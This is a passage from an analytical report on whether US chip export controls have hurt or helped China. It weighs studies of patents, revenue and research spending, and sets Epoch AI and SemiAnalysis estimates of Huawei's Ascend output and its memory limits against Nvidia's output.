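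A rise in weak applications would explain much of the conflict between findings on patents. Chinese firms file some patents to qualify for subsidies, and Hayakawa and Yang found that sanctioned firms received about 23 per cent more in subsidies. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese patenting as a whole has become narrower and less innovative over time.

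Foreign partnerships are another likely reason the results differ. In the World Bank data, the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed no fewer patents, and on some measures filed more, so the average effect depends on the mix of firms in the sample. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patenting among unsanctioned Chinese firms whose technologies the sanctioned fields draw on. This resembles the supplier result from 2007 and gives some statistical support to Triolo's view that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers, which are similarly upstream of chip factories.

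Differences in timing don't fully explain the studies' conflicting results. Using data from 2010 to 2017, Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found that sanctions reduced innovation at first and encouraged it later. But Zhang and colleagues found an increase in the first year, and Cao and colleagues found a fall in high-technology patents that grew larger after two years.

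The large fall in revenue is consistent with the studies that found more research, because a firm can spend more on research even as it shrinks. Huawei's research budget rose from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang, although the sanctions hurt its sales badly. But few firms have Huawei's resources, and a firm that has lost more than half its revenue will usually struggle to pay for years of additional research.

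Albertson and colleagues work for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They had enough data for only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list. They required at least three years of accounts after the sanctions, which excluded firms that collapsed quickly, so their finding of no effect on solvency is unsurprising. They may also have overestimated the fall in revenue, since they could not see whether sanctioned firms moved business to new companies that were not on the list.

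### Why the 2022 rules are harder to test

None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 rules. Those rules applied to all of China, so there are no unaffected Chinese chipmakers or AI companies to compare against. Most of the data end in 2022 or earlier, before the controls on high-bandwidth memory and before Huawei's recent growth in AI accelerators.

Even the Entity List affects the unsanctioned firms that studies use for comparison. Crosignani, Han and colleagues found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* that American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers in general, including some that the controls did not target. The studies understate the harm to sanctioned firms if the comparison firms also lost suppliers, and they understate the stimulus to develop substitutes if the comparison firms also started developing them out of fear, as Triolo's interviews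 with chipmakers suggest.

A patent is also weak evidence of manufacturing ability. SMIC could patent a way of printing 7nm circuits on older machines and still lose most of its large AI processors to defects. To test whether the controls made Chinese chipmaking more capable, economists would need yield and output data from individual factories, which Chinese firms rarely publish.

### What the controls cost American firms

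The claim that the controls left the United States worse off rests partly on damage to its own companies. Crosignani and colleagues, in a study first issued as a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, estimated that affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. The suppliers' profits and employment also fell, and they did not replace their Chinese customers with new ones at home or in allied countries. The $130 billion is a one-off fall in investors' valuation of the companies, based mostly on expected future profits, not an annual loss of sales. It also covers many industries besides chips.

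Companies that lose value do not necessarily spend less on research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* studied 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries, and classed a company as affected if its managers had told investors that the controls affected it. The affected companies spent 68 per cent more on research in the two years after October 2022 than in the two years before, while the others spent 27 per cent more.

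As a difference-in-differences estimate, this would imply that losing Chinese customers raised research spending by 41 percentage points, which is hard to believe. More likely, as CSIS also suggests, the affected companies were the ones selling into the AI boom. Their research spending might have grown even faster with Chinese sales. But the boom cannot explain what happened after Huawei's listing in 2019, when affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30 per cent.

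Anwar and colleagues found, in data ending in 2021, that American suppliers of sanctioned Chinese firms innovated less. Their result and the CSIS figures may both be right, since the leading chip companies have large profits and customers worldwide, and a smaller supplier that depends on a few Chinese buyers has neither. The leading chip companies matter most for the American lead in AI, and there is no sign yet that the controls have reduced their research.

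## Evidence from production counts: how much computing power China can make

Washington set out to limit China's computing power, which AI developers need and which market shares and patents do not measure. Analysts estimate computing power by multiplying the number of chips a company makes by the performance of each one.

### Chips times performance

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI, applied this method to Huawei and Nvidia in 2026. It counts computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, counts as about half of one.

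Epoch estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia would make 3.9 times as many chips and its average chip would be about 6.6 times as powerful (3.9 H100-equivalents against 0.59). Even at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei, its output would be only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

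The estimate for Huawei is not obviously too low. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of the year, so Huawei would have to ship over 900,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million.

Rated speed probably overstates Huawei's useful output relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's better software keeps its chips busier. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the older Ascend 910C delivered 60 per cent of the H100's performance, despite nearly matching it on paper. But rated speed also leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory, which often matters more when a model is answering users, and Huawei is closer to Nvidia on that measure.

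Nvidia sells to the whole world, so 3.8 per cent is not China's share of global computing power. But the figure can be used to roughly test the claim that the controls left China with more computing power. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of the AI computing power produced in China, which puts the national total near 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Assuming that Chinese firms would have made none of this without the controls is very generous to the critics. Even then, China would have lost computing power if, with free access, it would have bought 5 per cent or more of Nvidia's output on top of what it gets now.

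It very probably would have. China supplied 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. That share might have fallen anyway, since American cloud companies now spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, but it would have had to fall a long way to change this conclusion. McGuire also attributes much of China's low spending to the chip shortage.

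### What limits Huawei's output

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect. Samsung delivered 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement and enforcement, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

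After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the number of silicon wafers it starts each month for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so capacity added late in the year contributes little to that year's output. CXMT is building much of this capacity with foreign machines. It bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it feared being put on the Entity List, but it was still not on the list in September 2025.

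Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. If Beijing had thought the HBM controls were helping its industry, it would have had little reason to use bargaining power to get them lifted.

The next limit is the process node. SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI estimates that without EUV machines, SMIC is likely to stay at the equivalent of 5nm to 7nm until at least the end of the decade.

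Low yields have already affected Huawei's designs. The 910C, its 2025 chip, contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The 950, its 2026 chip, relies much more on SMIC and contains two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each. At the illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre used earlier, the smaller size raises the share of flawless pieces from 26 to 45 per cent. Huawei gets more working chips from each wafer, but each chip can do less computing. This trade-off probably explains why the 950 is slower on paper than the 910C.

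Packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one device, will become more important over Huawei's next two chip generations. Huawei plans to double performance with each, so the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the gain must therefore come from using larger pieces of silicon or putting more of them in each package. A packaging failure wastes everything already in the package.

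China's chip-packaging firms are experienced, and US controls don't cover most of the machines that bond layers of silicon together. Huawei plans to use such bonding to stack processors in its AI chips from 2030. But Nvidia's Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly do the same with far denser silicon.

### Where the memory comes from

Epoch AI broke down its estimate of 1.5 million chips by memory source. The table adds each group's computing power, calculated from the 950's rated speed, with the remainder assigned to the 910C.

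| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, or HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About two-thirds of the chips use memory that could come from Chinese suppliers. Huawei relied mainly on Korean memory in 2025, so this is a very fast switch, and the 2024 rule is the obvious cause.

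The replacement is worse, however, because the 950PR reads its memory half as fast as the 910C does. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for processing a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic. It saves its scarce HBM for chips that generate the answer, which requires reading the model's data from memory repeatedly.

Chips with foreign memory still provide about 43 per cent of Huawei's computing power, and many of those also contain processors made by TSMC. TSMC produced nearly 3 million of these processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's chips. Chips with Chinese HBM, which come closest to a self-sufficient modern accelerator, equal about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

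### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch's main projection counts only Ascend chips with Chinese HBM. It assumes that CXMT meets the SemiAnalysis forecast, that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that a smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much. On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly eight times its 2026 output with Chinese HBM, while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million.

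Production that relies on Chinese HBM grows very fast, narrowing Nvidia's lead over it from nearly 200 times to about 100 times. But Huawei's total output falls relative to Nvidia's, from almost 4 per cent to 1 per cent, because the stockpile is gone. The 1 per cent figure is pessimistic for Huawei, since it leaves out smuggling and any further chips like the 950PR. Epoch also tried an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic supply, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei's output would then reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

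The gap also comes to depend less on HBM supply and more on how much computing power each company gets from its memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If this is right, the HBM controls will matter less each year and the older restrictions on lithography will matter more.

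Epoch's estimate for 2030 is rougher and uses optimistic assumptions. If Chinese firms process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. This would be at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Huawei now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026), three quarters earlier than previously planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Epoch had expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, apparently comparing Rubin with the 950. Epoch's figures imply that Nvidia's chip would be about nine times as powerful as the 960. However, the earlier launch does not increase the supply of memory.

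### Why chips may differ from solar panels

In the autumn 2025 ChinaTalk interview with Chris McGuire, host Jordan Schneider argued that in solar panels and electric cars, China beat Western companies that were neglecting the technology or barely existed. In chips, he said, China has to catch up with Nvidia and TSMC while investors put large sums into both. McGuire agreed and added that China has to do it without the machines its rivals use, which he called the most complicated on earth.

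To support this, he calculated that if Nvidia made 7 to 8 million chips in 2027, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's best, Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match it. By December he had lowered the ratio to 17, and Huawei's new schedule would lower it further, but even at a ratio of nine, Huawei would need about 70 million chips.

McGuire grants that Huawei struggles partly because chipmaking is hard and only partly because of the controls. The production gap therefore does not measure the effect of the controls. Patel and colleagues come closer to measuring it, but only for HBM. They estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascends in 2026 if it had enough memory for every processor that Chinese factories could supply. Compared with Epoch's figure of 1.5 million, that would mean the memory shortage cuts Huawei's potential output by more than two-thirds. This is one firm's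 forecast, and the same report was badly wrong about Huawei's actual output.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a figure McGuire defended at the time. Epoch estimates Huawei's output alone at 800,000, and SemiAnalysis estimates it at 805,000. Both counts include chips with foreign parts, which may explain some of the gap with the official figure. But IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2025, so the official figure was too low as a guide to what Chinese customers would receive.

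McGuire's own central forecast, of 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026, was also too low. He also gave a deliberately high forecast of 800,000 and then 2 million, which would put Huawei's output at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026. Epoch's estimate for 2026 almost exactly matches that forecast. McGuire's central forecast for 2025 was off by a factor of two, but the gap between Huawei and Nvidia is so large that this hardly affects his conclusion.

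SemiAnalysis made the opposite mistake about 2026. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei's output would fall, because CXMT would make only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei is instead on course to nearly double its output. The forecast for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch's later figure of 240,000 chips, but Epoch used SemiAnalysis data, so the two are not independent. SemiAnalysis underestimated Huawei's output because the stockpile lasted longer than it expected, some smuggling continued, and Huawei built half its chips with the slower memory that SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

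These misses support the critics on one point, because people who favoured the controls repeatedly underestimated how well Huawei would work around them. Epoch's projections could be too low for the same reason, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more to change the overall conclusion.

### What Chinese AI companies say and do

Chinese developers describe a severe shortage of computing power. DeepSeek named access to it as its biggest constraint in a December 2025 technical paper, according to McGuire. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, as eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to Business Today's *'Stretched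 thin'* (2026).

Executives may exaggerate a shortage to lower expectations or to persuade Beijing to allow more imports. DeepSeek's prices are harder to dismiss, because high prices drive away users the company wants. When it previewed its V4 models in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek expected the problem to last until Huawei shipped large numbers of 950PR systems in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported.

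DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half the number that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can supply, and DeepSeek has no plans to train models on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

DeepSeek has reason to be cautious about training. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Others have since done better:

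- Zhipu said that it trained an image model released in January 2026 entirely on Chinese chips, according to TrendForce.
- Huawei's chips did part of the training for DeepSeek's V4-Flash.
- A Huawei-led team reported using 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for the later, lighter stage of training on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.
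- The delivery company Meituan appears to have trained a model of about a trillion parameters on 50,000 Ascends, as Triolo described it in *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*.

Most of these reports come from the companies themselves, but together they suggest that training on Ascend chips, which used to fail, now works, though it is still difficult. This supports Triolo's view that the controls pushed developers to improve Huawei's software.

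### Triolo's reply

Triolo objects to comparing single chips at all, arguing that the performance of whole systems now matters more. Huawei is very good at optical networking, and its CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend chips at full speed, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72 chips. A Huawei system of 8,192 chips is due in late 2026. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne.

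A system of linked chips can approach the combined speed of its chips but cannot exceed it. Epoch's totals already count every Ascend at full rated speed, and McGuire likewise assumed that Huawei could link chips with no loss. Real systems lose some speed. In the 8,192-chip design, distant chips communicate through shared connections that can become congested, so performance depends on software that keeps most traffic local.

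Triolo also expects SMIC to increase its advanced capacity soon, perhaps doubling it. He describes chip start-ups losing their promised wafers to richer customers, so SMIC's capacity clearly limits some companies. For Huawei, extra processors would be little use without memory, unless it makes more chips like the 950PR. Even if Huawei doubled its output and nothing else changed, it would reach less than 8 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 total.

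His point about foreign data centres is stronger. Chinese companies can legally train models on Nvidia chips rented in Japan, Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Counts of Chinese production leave these chips out, so Chinese labs can use more computing power than the production figures suggest, perhaps much more. But renting is evidence that the controls have gaps. It doesn't make China more self-sufficient, and it brings Nvidia the business that, according to the backfire argument, the company has lost.

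Finally, Triolo cites Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as evidence that the best Chinese models are only two or three months behind the best American ones. The figure is his own judgement, and he acknowledges that it depends on which tests one uses. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had warned in January 2026 that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

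Even if Triolo is right, the controls could be working despite a small gap, because the leading Chinese models still depend largely on Nvidia chips. But the controls may also have helped China by making its researchers more efficient. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing power, though they cannot show that the controls caused the shift.

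Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. DeepSeek could build V4-Pro and still lack the chips to offer it widely. That shortage matters for a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy or armed forces, even if the model is only a few months behind.
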